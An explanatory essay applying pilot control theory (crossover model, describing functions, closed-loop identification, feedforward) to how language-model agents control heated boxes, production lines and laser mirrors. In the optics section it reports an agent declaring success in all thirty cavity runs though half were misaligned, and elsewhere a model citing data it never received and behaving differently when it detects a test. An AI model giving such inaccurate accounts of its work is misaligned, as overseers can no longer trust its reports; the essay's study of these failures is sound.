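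The data also come only from highly motivated, well-trained men giving the task their full attention. McRuer and Krendel regard the values as the best that a pilot can be expected to produce. During training the gain rises and the delay falls, so a beginner's values would be worse and less steady. A beginner's behaviour can still be close to linear, though. *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025) reports that a linear model fitted novices' tracking of a moving target to within about 4 to 6 per cent on each axis of position. But an operator can be linear without following the crossover model. For example, a novice who pushed in exact proportion to the error would be linear, but the loop would be unstable with K/s².

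Sudden jumps in the target's position are another exception. The pilot takes a moment to react, then makes a rapid movement, and only afterwards settles into the kind of correction that the crossover model describes. The rapid movement is not proportional to the error. With K/s², the pilot moves the stick hard one way and then hard the other, which is close to the fastest possible way to cover the distance. The model may also stop describing the pilot's behaviour when the display is different, the signal is predictable or the machine changes suddenly.

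The MIT slides also make the more general criticism that the model treats the human as a black box fitted to data and cannot account for an operator's strategies, which often change. This criticism is fair, because the crossover model describes the result of adaptation but not how the pilot adapts.

### Why the regularity belongs to the loop

The pilot's own part was an integrator with one machine and close to a differentiator with another. Only the product of pilot and machine, ωc · e^(−τs)/s, was constant, and in the words of MIT OpenCourseWare, human and plant are "modeled as a team". Nothing in the records suggests that pilots have this rule in their heads.

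Most of this adaptation follows from the engineering of feedback loops. A loop needs high gain at low frequencies to follow its input, but to stay stable its gain must fall below one before the lag reaches 180 degrees. A gain that falls as 1/ω comes with 90 degrees of lag, which leaves 90 for the delay. A gain that falls as 1/ω² comes with 180 degrees, which leaves none. A constant gain cannot be both high at low frequencies and below one at the frequencies where the delay would make the loop unstable. An engineer designing an automatic controller for the same machines would therefore aim for much the same shape around crossover. The specifically human contributions are the size of the delay, the extra delay for generating lead, and the remnant.

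Pilots learn to meet the requirement through practice, because a trainee who gets the loop wrong sees the error grow. If this explanation is right, pilots should be most alike where stability depends on what they do, and free to differ elsewhere. McRuer and Krendel report that pattern. From run to run, a pilot's describing function for K/s or K/s² varied widely at low frequencies but little around crossover. With a runaway element, where any lapse lets the error grow, the variation was practically negligible. Individual pilots also had consistent habits at low frequencies, where their behaviour had little effect on stability, and McRuer and Krendel call these personal "style".

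*A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) builds on the same idea. It uses the crossover loop as a reference, and the simulated pilot adjusts its control law until pilot and aircraft together behave like that reference.

### Whether language-model agents do anything similar

Nobody appears to have tested for a crossover-like regularity in language models. The test would keep the model and harness fixed, change the controlled element, and check whether the product of the agent and the controlled element keeps the same form.

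Testing an agent in one room would not show whether it adapts. For changes that are quick compared with the hours a room takes to cool, a heated room behaves much like K/s, so an agent that always sets the heater in proportion to the error would produce the crossover form without adapting. The experimenter has to change the room. With a heater of twice the power, a pilot-like agent would learn to halve its settings. With underfloor heating, where a concrete slab warms up before the room does, the controlled element moves towards K/s², and a pilot-like agent would start to act on how fast the temperature was changing. An agent that did neither would be a fixed component, and we could infer little about the next building from its describing function.

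The closest published work varies the operator and keeps the plant fixed, whereas a crossover test needs the reverse. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) put language models in charge of a physical greenhouse testbed and compared three versions under the same operating conditions: one with only a prompt, one that could query past data, and one with a prediction model. Nosrati and colleagues describe agents that propose the gains for a conventional controller and refine them from its performance. The resulting loop may well have the crossover shape, since the usual design methods favour it, but the conventional controller closes the loop and the agent tunes that controller.

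*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) analyses a system in which a conventional controller acts every few milliseconds and a language model resets its parameters every few seconds or minutes, using measurements that are out of date by the time it responds. The stability result assumes that the inner loop is stable with its nominal parameters and that the model's errors are bounded. This is sensible engineering, but the language model does not have to stabilise the machine itself, which is the demand that shaped the pilots' behaviour.

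There is more evidence on how results change with the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a benchmark score belongs to a model and a harness together. In its control-theory terms, the harness is the controller, and the model is an open-loop policy that receives only the input the harness gives it and keeps no memory between calls. The measurement is the same whether we call the harness the controller or treat the pair as the operator, because an experimenter who records errors and actions is recording the pair.

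The study ran three models under three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, fetched relevant earlier steps and returned structured error messages. The full one added self-checks, output validation and rollback to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
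|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. Much of that ratio comes from the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately chose harnesses that differed. They do not claim that the figure is universal. They also count six of nine comparisons in which changing the harness reversed the order of two models. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

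Other studies find effects of very different sizes:

- Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes, and no harness was best throughout.
- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on simulated customer service fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the harness changed. That is four tasks out of 15.
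- Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that for open-weight models the harness affected cost more than accuracy. Their coding benchmark is nearly saturated, with the best systems above 99 per cent, so there was little room for accuracy to move.

*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual office tasks, comes closest to addressing the question of compensation. Claude Opus 4.8's scores ranged from 0.698 to 0.923 across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's stayed within 0.009 of each other. GLM-5.1's steadiness resembles that of a pilot who adjusts to each machine so that the loop behaves as before. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1's score changed more than any other model's, by 13 points, so its steadiness depends on the harnesses and the tasks. A constant success rate is also weak evidence that the loop behaves the same way, because two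 agents can finish the same share of tasks in different ways.

A harness is more like the pilot's stick than the aircraft. McRuer and Krendel found that replacing a stiff, spring-loaded stick with a free-moving one added about 0.1 seconds to the pilot's delay, so the operator changed even though the person and the machine did not. The harness experiments show a similar effect for agents. They do not show how an agent responds when the thing it controls changes, because none of them varied that separately.

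Zhang and colleagues define three control-related quantities but did not measure them in the experiment. Stability means that the expected distance from the goal never grows, context drift is how far the text the model sees has moved from the original task, and control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a failure and a correction reaching the model. They also describe, but have not run, a test that would shuffle the retrieved context and add errors of a few per cent to the numbers that tools return, to see whether the agent's output changes disproportionately. This would test sensitivity to disturbances, not adaptation to a new controlled element.

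An agent may not adapt as pilots did. Pilots had hours of practice in which they could see the swings that a bad control law produced. A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it can adapt within a run only through the text in its context. It may recognise the problem from its training and apply a textbook rule, or write a small program to run the heater, and either could give good control from the first reading. But if it has to learn by trial how the room responds, it needs to see its earlier settings and the temperatures that followed. No model can learn this way if the harness supplies only the latest temperature.

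## Measuring a controller inside its loop, and what language-model experiments have measured

To forecast how a loop will behave, an engineer needs the operator's describing function, Yp. In a closed loop, the error affects the action and the action affects the next error, so a log of errors and control actions mixes the two relations. AI agents leave such logs wherever they work, but this mixing makes it harder to estimate Yp by the obvious method, fitting a linear rule that connects errors to actions.

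### Why a log of normal running misleads

Suppose the target temperature never changes and no draught disturbs the room. The temperature then moves only because the heater moves it. Measured from the target, the output is Yc · c, so the error is

e = −Yc · c, or c = −(1/Yc) · e

This holds exactly, no matter who or what sets the heater. An analyst who fits a linear rule to the log will get a perfect fit, but the rule will describe the room rather than the controller.

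Usually there is also a forcing function i, and the operator adds some noise n of its own. The loop then obeys e = i − Yc · c and c = Yp · e + n. Solving the two equations together gives

e = (i − Yc · n) / (1 + YpYc)

c = (Yp · i + n) / (1 + YpYc)

The noise appears in both lines, because it travels round the loop and comes back as error. The naive estimate of Yp takes the average product of output and error at one frequency and divides it by the average power of the error. If the noise has nothing to do with the forcing function, the products of i and n average out to zero, and what remains is

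naive estimate = (Yp · Φii − Yc* · Φnn) / (Φii + |Yc|² · Φnn)

Φii and Φnn are the power of the forcing function and of the operator's noise at that frequency. Yc* is the complex conjugate of Yc, with the same magnitude and opposite phase. With no noise, the formula gives Yp. As the noise grows, the terms in Φii become negligible, and since |Yc|² equals Yc times Yc*, the estimate tends to −1/Yc. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in measuring pilots.

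Take one frequency at which Yp = 2 and Yc = 1. The estimate is then (2 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the noise power divided by the power of the forcing function:

| Noise power ÷ signal power | Naive estimate (true value 2) | Correlation ρ² of error and output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 100 | −0.97 | 0.91 |

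When the noise has twice the power of the signal, the operator seems not to respond to the error at all. With four times the power, the operator seems to push in the wrong direction. More worrying, the last column shows a good fit at both ends of the table, so an analyst can't tell from a high correlation whether the estimate describes the operator or the environment.

For a room that behaves like K/s, −1/Yc means a heater setting proportional to how fast the temperature is rising. This would be absurd as a description of an agent, since no sensible agent turns the heating up because the room is getting warmer. It instead describes the heater's effect on the room, where a higher setting makes the temperature rise faster. Most real logs would fall between the extremes, and nothing about the estimate would look absurd.

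### When the order of events helps

Part of the trouble comes from frequency analysis itself, which uses the whole record at once and so cannot rule out an effect that comes before its cause. *Closed-Loop Identification of Baroreflex Properties in the Frequency Domain* (Kawada, Saku and Miyamoto, 2021) makes this point about the reflex that steadies blood pressure. In that loop, nerves act as the operator and the circulation is the controlled element.

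In the undisturbed room with one reading a minute, the heater setting at noon fits perfectly with the change in error between noon and 12:01, but the agent could not have used the 12:01 reading to choose that setting. An ordinary regression can account for this by relating each action only to readings the agent already had. The harness makes this easy because it can save the exact text that came before each action, whereas nobody could record exactly what a pilot had noticed.

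The regression works if each of the agent's departures from its rule is independent of the earlier ones, but the bias returns if departures persist. Suppose an agent's rule is to remove half of the remaining error at each step, nothing from outside disturbs the room, and successive departures have a correlation of 0.5. A regression on a long log would estimate that the agent removes only a fifth of the error. The estimate is too low because a departure that keeps the heater set too high also makes the room too warm, so high settings appear in the log alongside negative errors.

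Language-model agents can carry mistakes over because they reread what they wrote. If an agent wrongly writes in its notes that the heater is weak, it will read that note at the next step and the one after.

Some methods need no outside disturbance. *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance* estimates how people control their balance while simply standing. The method assumes that the system is linear, has a limited number of states, and is driven by random internal noise. But much of the reason to study an agent is to find out whether those assumptions hold.

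### Injecting a known signal

The safer remedy is to add a signal that the experimenter chose, and to correlate everything with that signal instead of with the error. The operator's noise cannot have influenced it. Averaged against i, the two equations for the loop become

output ÷ forcing function = Yp / (1 + YpYc)

error ÷ forcing function = 1 / (1 + YpYc)

and dividing the first by the second gives Yp. In the worked example, the two ratios are 2/3 and 1/3, and their quotient is 2, whatever the power of the noise. The noise still matters, because it makes any single run inaccurate, but its effect now shrinks as the runs add up. In the naive estimate, more data only brings the analyst closer to the wrong number. *NeuroControl of movement*, a paper on diagnosing movement disorders, accordingly calls precise, well-known perturbations essential for measuring inside a closed loop.

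An experimenter could also keep the target constant and introduce the signal by secretly adding a few per cent to the heater setting or taking a few off. The algebra is the same, with the added amount in place of i. To the agent, the effect looks like a change in the weather, which may be an advantage, since some models behave differently when they detect a test.

Another option is to cut the loop. Kawada and colleagues used data from anaesthetised rabbits in which experimenters had isolated the pressure sensors in the neck from the rest of the circulation. A pump switched the pressure at the sensors randomly between two levels every half second, regardless of what the heart did. This gave a reliable result to check closed-loop methods against. Even the proper closed-loop method was less accurate when the nerves or the circulation were very noisy.

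An experimenter could likewise show an agent a prewritten list of temperatures. A reflex under anaesthesia will keep responding to a pump, but an agent that can read its own history may notice after ten readings that its actions have no effect, conclude that the heater is broken, and stop behaving like a controller.

### Why sums of sine waves, and why they must look random

McRuer and Krendel's preferred signal is a sum of sine waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles in the run. In a run of 360 one-minute readings, the waves might complete 2, 5, 11, 23 and 47 cycles, with periods from three hours down to about eight minutes. The test signal then contains only those five frequencies. Anything the agent does at 3, 4 or 6 cycles per run is remnant, and its size gives a rough estimate of the noise at the nearby test frequencies. None of the five numbers is a multiple of another,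 so if the heater reaches full power and clips one wave, the harmonics don't fall on another test frequency.

The sum of waves has to look random because operators exploit patterns. McRuer and Krendel warn that an operator who detects the "internal coherence" of a signal may adopt "a higher level of behavior". A pilot who can predict a wave moves the stick in time with it rather than only correcting errors. The measurement would still produce a number, but it would describe a different kind of control. With an agent, the experimenter would also have to withhold any tool for running code, because the agent could use it to fit the waves.

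Longer runs average out more noise and capture slower waves, but Kawada and colleagues point out that too long a run breaks the assumption that the system stays the same throughout. They cut the rabbit recordings into overlapping segments of about 100 seconds and discarded the first two minutes. The ventilator inflated the rabbits' lungs 35 times a minute, which put a false peak in the estimated response at that frequency. A dip in the correlation at the same frequency showed that the peak was false.

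Studies of people routinely use these methods. *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System* fits separate linear models for standing on a normal surface and on a short one, because balance control changes with the surface. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* uses frequency-based measurement in a manual tracking task to identify the controller people have learned by a given stage of practice.

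### Two experiments with a heated box

Language models rarely close the inner loop themselves, according to *Large Language Models in the Loop*, but a few experiments let them control the actuators.

The physical greenhouse in *Large Language Models for Control* is an acrylic box of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres that contains a live plant, a 100-watt heater and two fans. GPT-4o, a 2024 model since overtaken by others, set the heater's power in steps of 5 per cent and turned the fans on or off. The experimenters sampled the temperature once a minute.

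All versions of the controller followed the changing target. The lowest average errors came from the version that could look up old experiments and from one that could test its plans on a small neural network trained to predict the temperature. A predictor did not guarantee accuracy, and some assisted versions kept oscillating near the target. When the prompt made saving the fan the first priority, the versions with predictors used the fan less, and their errors grew whenever the target fell.

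A describing function would relate what the model saw to what it did, and the printed examples suggest that the model's own explanations of that relation may be unreliable. In one run, the query for past temperatures failed, but the model still set the heater to 75 per cent, citing historical data. In another, the target was 30 degrees, and the predictor gave 30.08 degrees for full power and 28.93 for 80 per cent. The model chose 80 per cent, which the accompanying summary wrongly describes as the prediction closest to 30.

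The version without tools may not need a closed-loop measurement. Its prompt gives the target, the current temperature and the outside temperature, but no history. If the model receives nothing else, its control law is a table with three inputs, which an experimenter can fill in by asking the model about each combination. Noise cannot feed back through the loop and distort this test. However, a control law without history cannot respond to the rate of change.

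Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) compared five models on a box of the same size: Gemma-3 1B, Phi-4 Mini, Mistral 7B, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o. Each run lasted about 360 minutes, in 60-second steps, with a target that changed over time. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current agents.

The equation for the box is

dT/dt = H/(ρVCp) − F · (T − Tamb)/V

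where H is the heating power, F the airflow from the fan, T and Tamb the temperatures inside and outside, V the volume, and ρ and Cp the density and heat capacity of air. With the fan off, the second term vanishes and the box is exactly K/s. The printed output of the prediction tool implies that full power warms it by about 0.26 degrees a minute. With the fan on, the box drifts back towards the outside temperature with a time constant of about 26 minutes. An agent that switches the fan therefore changes its own controlled element in the middle of the run.

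Without restrictions on the actuators, Qwen-3 tracked the target with a mean absolute error of 0.086 degrees. Mistral and GPT-4o had errors below one degree, and the two smallest models kept the temperature several degrees too low for most of the run. When the prompt made minimizing heater use the top priority, Qwen-3's error was 0.098 degrees and GPT-4o's was below 0.2, while Mistral almost stopped heating and had an error of 6.5 degrees. When the top priority was minimizing fan use instead, Qwen-3's error was 0.104 degrees and GPT-4o did markedly worse than before.

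These are performance scores, and a controller's mistake can improve them. Gemma-3 tracked better when instructed to spare the heater, because it misinterpreted the instruction and used the heater more.

The study also prints the models' answers to single readings, with 20 degrees outside. They come closer to a control law:

| Model | 5° too cold | On target | 5° too hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | heater 100%, fan on | heater 0%, fan on | heater 0%, fan on |
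| Phi-4 Mini | heater 100% | heater 0%, fan on | heater 100% |
| Mistral 7B | heater 10% | both off | heater 0%, fan on |
| Qwen-3 14B | heater 80% | both off | heater 0%, fan on |
| GPT-4o | heater 80% | both off | heater 0%, fan on |

GPT-4o and Qwen-3 look like sensible proportional controllers here, but they behave differently in a running loop. Half an hour into a run, with the temperature within 0.02 degrees of the target, GPT-4o set the heater to 50 per cent, with the explanation that this was a slight reduction from the previous 70. Qwen-3 also set it to 50 per cent when the box was only 0.4 degrees too cold. It had set 80 per cent for an error of five degrees, so a proportional response would have been about 6 per cent.

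One possible explanation is that these models adjust their last setting instead of choosing a new one from the current error. An operator that does this integrates the error. The box with its fan off also integrates, so the loop would have two integrations and no phase margin. Consistent with this, Østensen and colleagues describe the heater power of both models as cyclic, rising gradually and falling again as the temperature reaches the target. But the target was moving, so even a good controller would produce some of this rise and fall. The printed readings are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Estimating Yp at several frequencies could distinguish them, because an integrating operator would lag by an extra quarter of a cycle.

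Mistral's behaviour shows how easily a delay in the result can be mistaken for a delay in the operator. The temperature it controlled followed the target 15 to 20 minutes late. A proportional controller with no delay of its own would produce the same lag if its gain were low. The heater has to stay on to keep up with a rising target, and such a controller keeps it on only while an error remains. The temperature then trails the target by 1/(K × gain) minutes. With K at 0.26 degrees a minute, a lag of 15 to 20 minutes corresponds to a gain of about 19 to 26 percentage points of heater per degree. At minute 30 Mistral gave 30 per cent for an error of two degrees, or 15 points per degree, which is close to that range. Its answer of 10 per cent for five degrees, or 2 points per degree, is far below it.

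The experimenters chose the target's movement, so an analyst could in principle estimate a rough describing function by correlating the recordings with that movement. The fan would have to stay fixed, or the analyst would need to treat it as a second controlled element. Any result would also be specific to a prompt that already contained part of a control law, the instruction to "use smaller control values" when the error is small.

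### A production line and three sets of mirrors

In *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a pilot study for the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, people and ChatGPT agents played a production manager. Each day for 25 days, they decided how much work entered a process with two stocks, trying to make the output match a target rate. The ChatGPT agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule that correctly accounts for Little's Law, which states that a stock equals the flow rate multiplied by the time each item spends in it.

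For example, if items spend four days in a stage and ten should leave each day, the stage has to hold forty. To raise the output to fifteen a day, a manager has to build the stock up to sixty and then cut the input back to fifteen. A manager who watches only the output will keep adding work for too long, like a bather who keeps turning the tap while the hot water is still in the pipe.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, also found weak control when language models ran a simulated supply chain. The agents acted short-sightedly and made the chain less efficient, though sharing information helped. This is compatible with the production study, because agents can do a task badly and still outperform people who do it worse.

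The production task is useful here because it compares agents with people, but its result is a ranking, which doesn't show whether the agents ignored work already in the process, reacted too strongly, or reacted late. Twenty-five decisions would also allow only a few slow test waves. Estimating a describing function would require a longer task and a varying target.

The most recent of these experiments uses stronger models, although even they are no longer at the frontier. Lopez, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories*, had agents align laser beams by turning motorised mirrors and looking at camera images. There was no fixed time step. Each turn consisted of one action and one new image, and the agent kept the whole history. The experimenters used ten misaligned starting positions for each of three rigs:

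- In an interferometer with four motor axes and a limit of 60 turns, two beams had to overlap at the centre of the image.
- In a two-mirror cavity with two axes and 50 turns, a faint beam had to overlap a bright one that could hide it.
- In a relay of four mirrors with eight axes and 100 turns, the beam had to reach a final point that received no light at first. The agent could have a robotic arm move the camera along the path.

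| Rig | Model | Runs aligned | Runs declared complete | Mean final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interferometer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 | 75 pixels |
| Interferometer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 10 | 161 pixels |
| Interferometer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 182 pixels |
| Cavity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 | 266 motor steps |
| Cavity | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 of 10 | 10 | 1,649 motor steps |
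| Cavity | Qwen3-VL 32B | 0 of 10 | 10 | 3,345 motor steps |
| Relay | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 10 | 10 | not given |
| Relay | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 10 | not given |

The agent declared success in all thirty cavity runs, but the mirrors were misaligned in half of them. An overseer therefore could not have used its declarations to tell which runs had succeeded.

In simulation, Lopez and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for searching with few trials. The optimiser received a numerical measure of the error, which the agent never saw. The optimiser performed about as well as the agent on the interferometer and eventually aligned the cavity more precisely. On the relay, it never got the beam past the third mirror, because every setting that left the final camera dark had the same score. The agent moved the camera upstream, found the beam, and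 aligned one stretch of the path at a time.

The agents tested the mirrors in roughly the way an investigator would like to test the agents. They moved one motor, watched which spot responded, worked out the sign and size of the effect, and then calculated where to move the motors. In the interferometer and the cavity, the prompts described much of this strategy, including checks on both sides of the target, but in the relay the agents chose the order of measurements themselves.

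This makes a describing function a poor summary of the optics runs. Early moves gather information and later ones correct the error. Near the end, a careful agent moves a beam out of line to confirm that it was in line. Under a linear rule, that check would look like a mistake. The naive estimate would also be wrong, because the starting misalignment is fixed and nearly all the movement in the images comes from the agent's own commands. The fit would return −1/Yc, the negative inverse of the mirrors' response, which is the relation the agent was itself working out.

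None of the four experiments was designed to measure an operator, and a score was the right result to report for their purposes. But a score cannot be carried over to a new plant, because it depends on both the agent and the plant. The sine-wave benchmark *MathBode* had the opposite limitation, since it used known waves but had no loop.

### An experiment that would give a describing function

A simulated room would be enough to measure an agent as a controller. The temperature changes at a rate proportional to the heater setting, measured from the level that balances the heat loss, so the room's transfer function is K/s. Each minute, the agent gets a temperature reading and returns a heater setting. It has its full history but no tool for running code. The prompt states the target and what the control does, but gives no advice on how to respond.

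The target follows the sum of five sine waves described above, with new starting points for the waves in every run so that no pattern repeats. The waves should be small enough to keep the heater away from its limits. If full power adds 0.26 degrees a minute, as in the heated box, then following an eight-minute wave only 0.1 degrees high requires the power to swing by about 32 percentage points either way. The harness must also show enough decimal places, since an agent that sees only whole degrees will not see that wave.

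Each run has 420 readings, and the analyst discards the first 60, taken while the agent adjusts to the room. Estimating Yp separately for each half of the remaining readings would show whether it drifts as the history grows. Doing twenty runs for each room, each starting from an empty history, would cut the random error in the average by a factor of about 4.5 compared with a single run. The Yp estimated from half the runs should be checked against the other half before anyone uses it to predict something new.

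It would be wise to test the whole procedure first on a dummy operator, a few lines of code that set the heater in proportion to the error and add persistent noise. If the analysis does not recover the gain set in the code, there is no reason to trust its results for the language model.

To test for pilot-like adaptation, the experimenter then doubles the heater's power in one room and, in another, puts a concrete slab with a ten-minute time constant between the heater and the air. The experimenter tests the room with both changes only after the forecasts are written down.

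Suppose the original room gives a crossover frequency of 0.3 radians per minute and an effective delay of 1.5 minutes. Two simple hypotheses then lead to very different forecasts:

| Room | Phase margin if the agent keeps the same law | Phase margin if it adapts as pilots do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64° | 64° |
| Double heater power | 38° | 64° |
| Slab | 18° | about 64°, less if lead costs extra delay |
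| Slab and double power (untried) | 3° | about 64°, with the same reservation |

If the agent keeps the same control law, the temperature in the untried room should swing with a period of about 27 minutes, and each disturbance should take many swings to die away. If it adapts, the room should be about as steady as the original. Measurements from the three rooms will show which hypothesis is closer, or whether the agent does something else, such as halving its gain for the stronger heater but not adjusting for the slab.

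With four rooms, twenty runs and 420 readings, the experiment takes 33,600 calls to the model. This is a modest number for a simulated task, and most of the work would be in the analysis.

The forecast for the fourth room should include the agent's gain and phase at the five frequencies as well as the typical error. It should also be compared with a simple guess that doesn't use describing functions, which is that the error in the fourth room will be like the error in the third, since those two rooms are the most alike. If that guess does as well as the fitted model, a table of scores is enough for this agent.

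A coding agent would need a different design, because there is no known way to add a sinusoidal disturbance to text inputs such as bug reports. An experimenter could plant known faults at random times and correlate the agent's edits with them. This would separate the agent's responses to the planted faults from its repairs of its own mistakes. It would also give a distribution of correction times, but not a gain or a phase margin.

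## Task dependence: how displays, predictability and instructions change the operator

The simulated-room experiment changes only the room. Researchers studying pilots had to control for much more than the vehicle, because the same person, with the same stick and simulated aircraft, can follow a different control law when the display shows one more line or the target's movement becomes familiar.

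### Four classes of variables

Each of McRuer and Krendel's four classes of conditions has a rough counterpart for an AI agent:

| Class | Example for a pilot | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | whether the display shows the target or only the error | the tools the harness offers and what each reading contains |
| Environmental | vibration, cabin temperature | length of the context, unrelated text in it |
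| Procedural | the briefing, the order of trials | wording of the prompt, worked examples in it |
| Operator-centred | training, fatigue, motivation | the model's training and version |

The display and the controlled element affect a pilot's behaviour most, because they determine what form of control law will keep the loop stable. As long as the crossover model holds, most other changes only shift the crossover frequency or the delay.

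Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for agents, and the heated-box experiments suggest it may not. Telling Mistral 7B to prioritize saving the heater made it almost stop heating, which is much more than a small adjustment to its gain.

The classes of variables are also harder to separate for an agent. A pilot feels vibration through the seat, hears the briefing and reads the display, but a language model receives nearly everything as text in one context. A long maintenance log in the prompt is an environmental variable if it is irrelevant, but it is also a task variable if one line records that the heater is new.

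The order of trials is easier to handle with an agent that starts every run with an empty history, because it carries nothing over from earlier runs. Pilots carry practice and habits from one condition to the next, so experimenters have to vary the order between subjects.

Even the description of the task can matter. Laboratory controls are often so abstract that, without a careful briefing, a pilot may respond as if playing pinball. Similarly, an agent might treat a column of numbers differently if the prompt says they are temperatures in a room with people in it.

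### From reacting to anticipating

In 1960 Krendel and McRuer proposed a theory of how control skill develops, which they called the Successive Organization of Perception. It has three stages, and an operator can move between them in either direction:

| Stage | What the operator relies on | A driver | The thermostat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | the error | follows the edge of the road in dense fog | reads "2 degrees too cold" |
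| Pursuit | the target and the output separately | sees the bend ahead and the car's place on the road | reads "target 21, room 19" |
| Precognitive | a learned pattern, with little feedback | overtakes in one practised movement | runs the heater by a timetable |

The crossover model describes the compensatory stage. In the pursuit stage, the operator adds feedforward, which is control action based on the target itself. Write i for the forcing function, Yi for the feedforward and Ye for the response to the error e. The control action is then

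c = Yi · i + Ye · e

and, leaving out noise, the error is

e = i · (1 − Yi·Yc) / (1 + Ye·Yc)

Feedback reduces the error by making the denominator large. This requires high gain, but the delay limits how high the gain can be. Feedforward reduces the error by making the numerator small. If Yi equals 1/Yc, the numerator is zero and the output follows the target exactly. Yi does not appear in the denominator, so feedforward does not affect whether the loop is stable.

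The operator needs to know how the controlled element responds. In the heated box with its fan off, full power warms the air by 0.26 degrees a minute. If the target rises by 0.13 degrees a minute, the right feedforward is half power, which the agent can apply before any error appears.

McRuer and Krendel report experiments on this shift with Yc = K and a random-looking target whose frequencies stayed below 4 radians per second. When the operators could see the target, their feedforward had a gain close to one and very little lag. They made up for their delay by extrapolating, and the rule that fitted their behaviour used the target's position and speed to predict 0.2 seconds ahead.

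A delay of 0.2 seconds produces a lag of 46 degrees when the target oscillates at 4 radians per second. Adding the distance the target would move in 0.2 seconds at its current speed reduces the lag to 7 degrees. At 10 radians per second, the same correction still leaves a lag of 51 degrees.

These measurements relied on the assumption that the errors were too small for feedback to contribute much. Other investigators avoided this assumption by adding an unrelated disturbance, which gave them a separate signal for each path. They found that the feedback path had a somewhat lower crossover frequency and more phase margin than in compensatory tracking. An operator with good feedforward can apparently use gentler feedback.

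How much a pursuit display helps depends on the machine being controlled. With K, it improved tracking between 1 and 10 radians per second. With K/s, it made little difference, and in one experiment the operators hardly used feedforward at all. With K/s², it gave a slight advantage, and pilots moved the stick less.

A display therefore makes a mode of control possible, but operators may not use it. According to Mulder and colleagues, people who can see more than the error may still respond only to the error because they lack experience, are under stress, or would not perform better with feedforward. McRuer and Krendel give the example of a very drunk driver who reverts to responding only to the error, edging along the kerb. Conversely, operators who see only the error may still learn to anticipate a predictable signal.

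### Feedforward at Delft

Drop, Pool and colleagues (2018) varied both the target's motion and the aircraft's dynamics in *Effects of Target Signal Shape and System Dynamics on Feedforward*. Twelve people used a sidestick to control the pitch of a simulated aircraft on a pursuit display. The aircraft's dynamics were K/s, K/s², or a system that behaves like K/s for slow inputs and K/s² for fast ones. The target stayed still, moved in ramps at constant speed, or moved in parabolas, speeding up steadily and then slowing down. A sum of twenty sine waves disturbed the aircraft throughout.

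Each person practised until their performance levelled off, then did five measured runs. The analysts fitted many candidate models and penalised complicated ones to avoid reporting feedforward where there was none.

| Controlled element | Ramps | Parabolas |
|---|---|---|
| K/s | feedforward in all 12 people, delay near zero | feedforward in all 12, negative delay |
| Intermediate | feedforward in all 12, delay near zero | feedforward in all 12, negative delay |
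| K/s² | inconsistent between people | feedforward in 10 of 12 |

With K/s and the intermediate system, the feedforward was close to 1/Yc for slow movements. A negative delay means that people began to respond before the target moved, which they could do because they had seen the same shapes many times. People tracked the parabolas better than the ramps, although Drop and colleagues had expected the parabolas to be harder to follow.

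The simulations in the same study show why anticipation helps. People smooth their feedforward commands, which the model represents with two lags of T seconds each. Together, the lags delay a slow signal by about 2T. The best feedforward delay was about −0.1 seconds when T was 0.05 and about −0.3 seconds when T was 0.15, so acting early almost exactly cancelled this delay.

With K/s² dynamics and ramps, the ideal feedforward is a short pulse at the start of the ramp and another at the end. A person's pulses are late and spread out, so they overlap with feedback that is already correcting the same error, and the combined response overshoots. The simulations therefore showed almost no benefit from feedforward in this condition. Five of the twelve people still seem to have used it, at about a fifth of the ideal strength.

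An earlier experiment that used targets made of many sine waves found the opposite, with little feedforward for K/s and strong feedforward for K/s². Knowing only the machine or only the target is therefore not enough to predict whether an operator will use feedforward.

Preview shows the operator where the target will be later, as the road ahead does for a driver. Mulder and colleagues say it almost always makes performance much better than in pursuit tracking. It also makes the operator's control behaviour harder to identify, because many ways of weighing the future path produce the same stick movements.

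A thermostat agent has preview if its prompt contains the day's schedule. Suppose the target will jump by 2.6 degrees at seven. The box needs ten minutes at full power to warm that much, so a sensible agent starts heating before seven. The log then shows the heater coming on while the error is zero. An analyst who expects the agent to respond only to errors would have to classify this early heating as remnant.

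### A single sine wave

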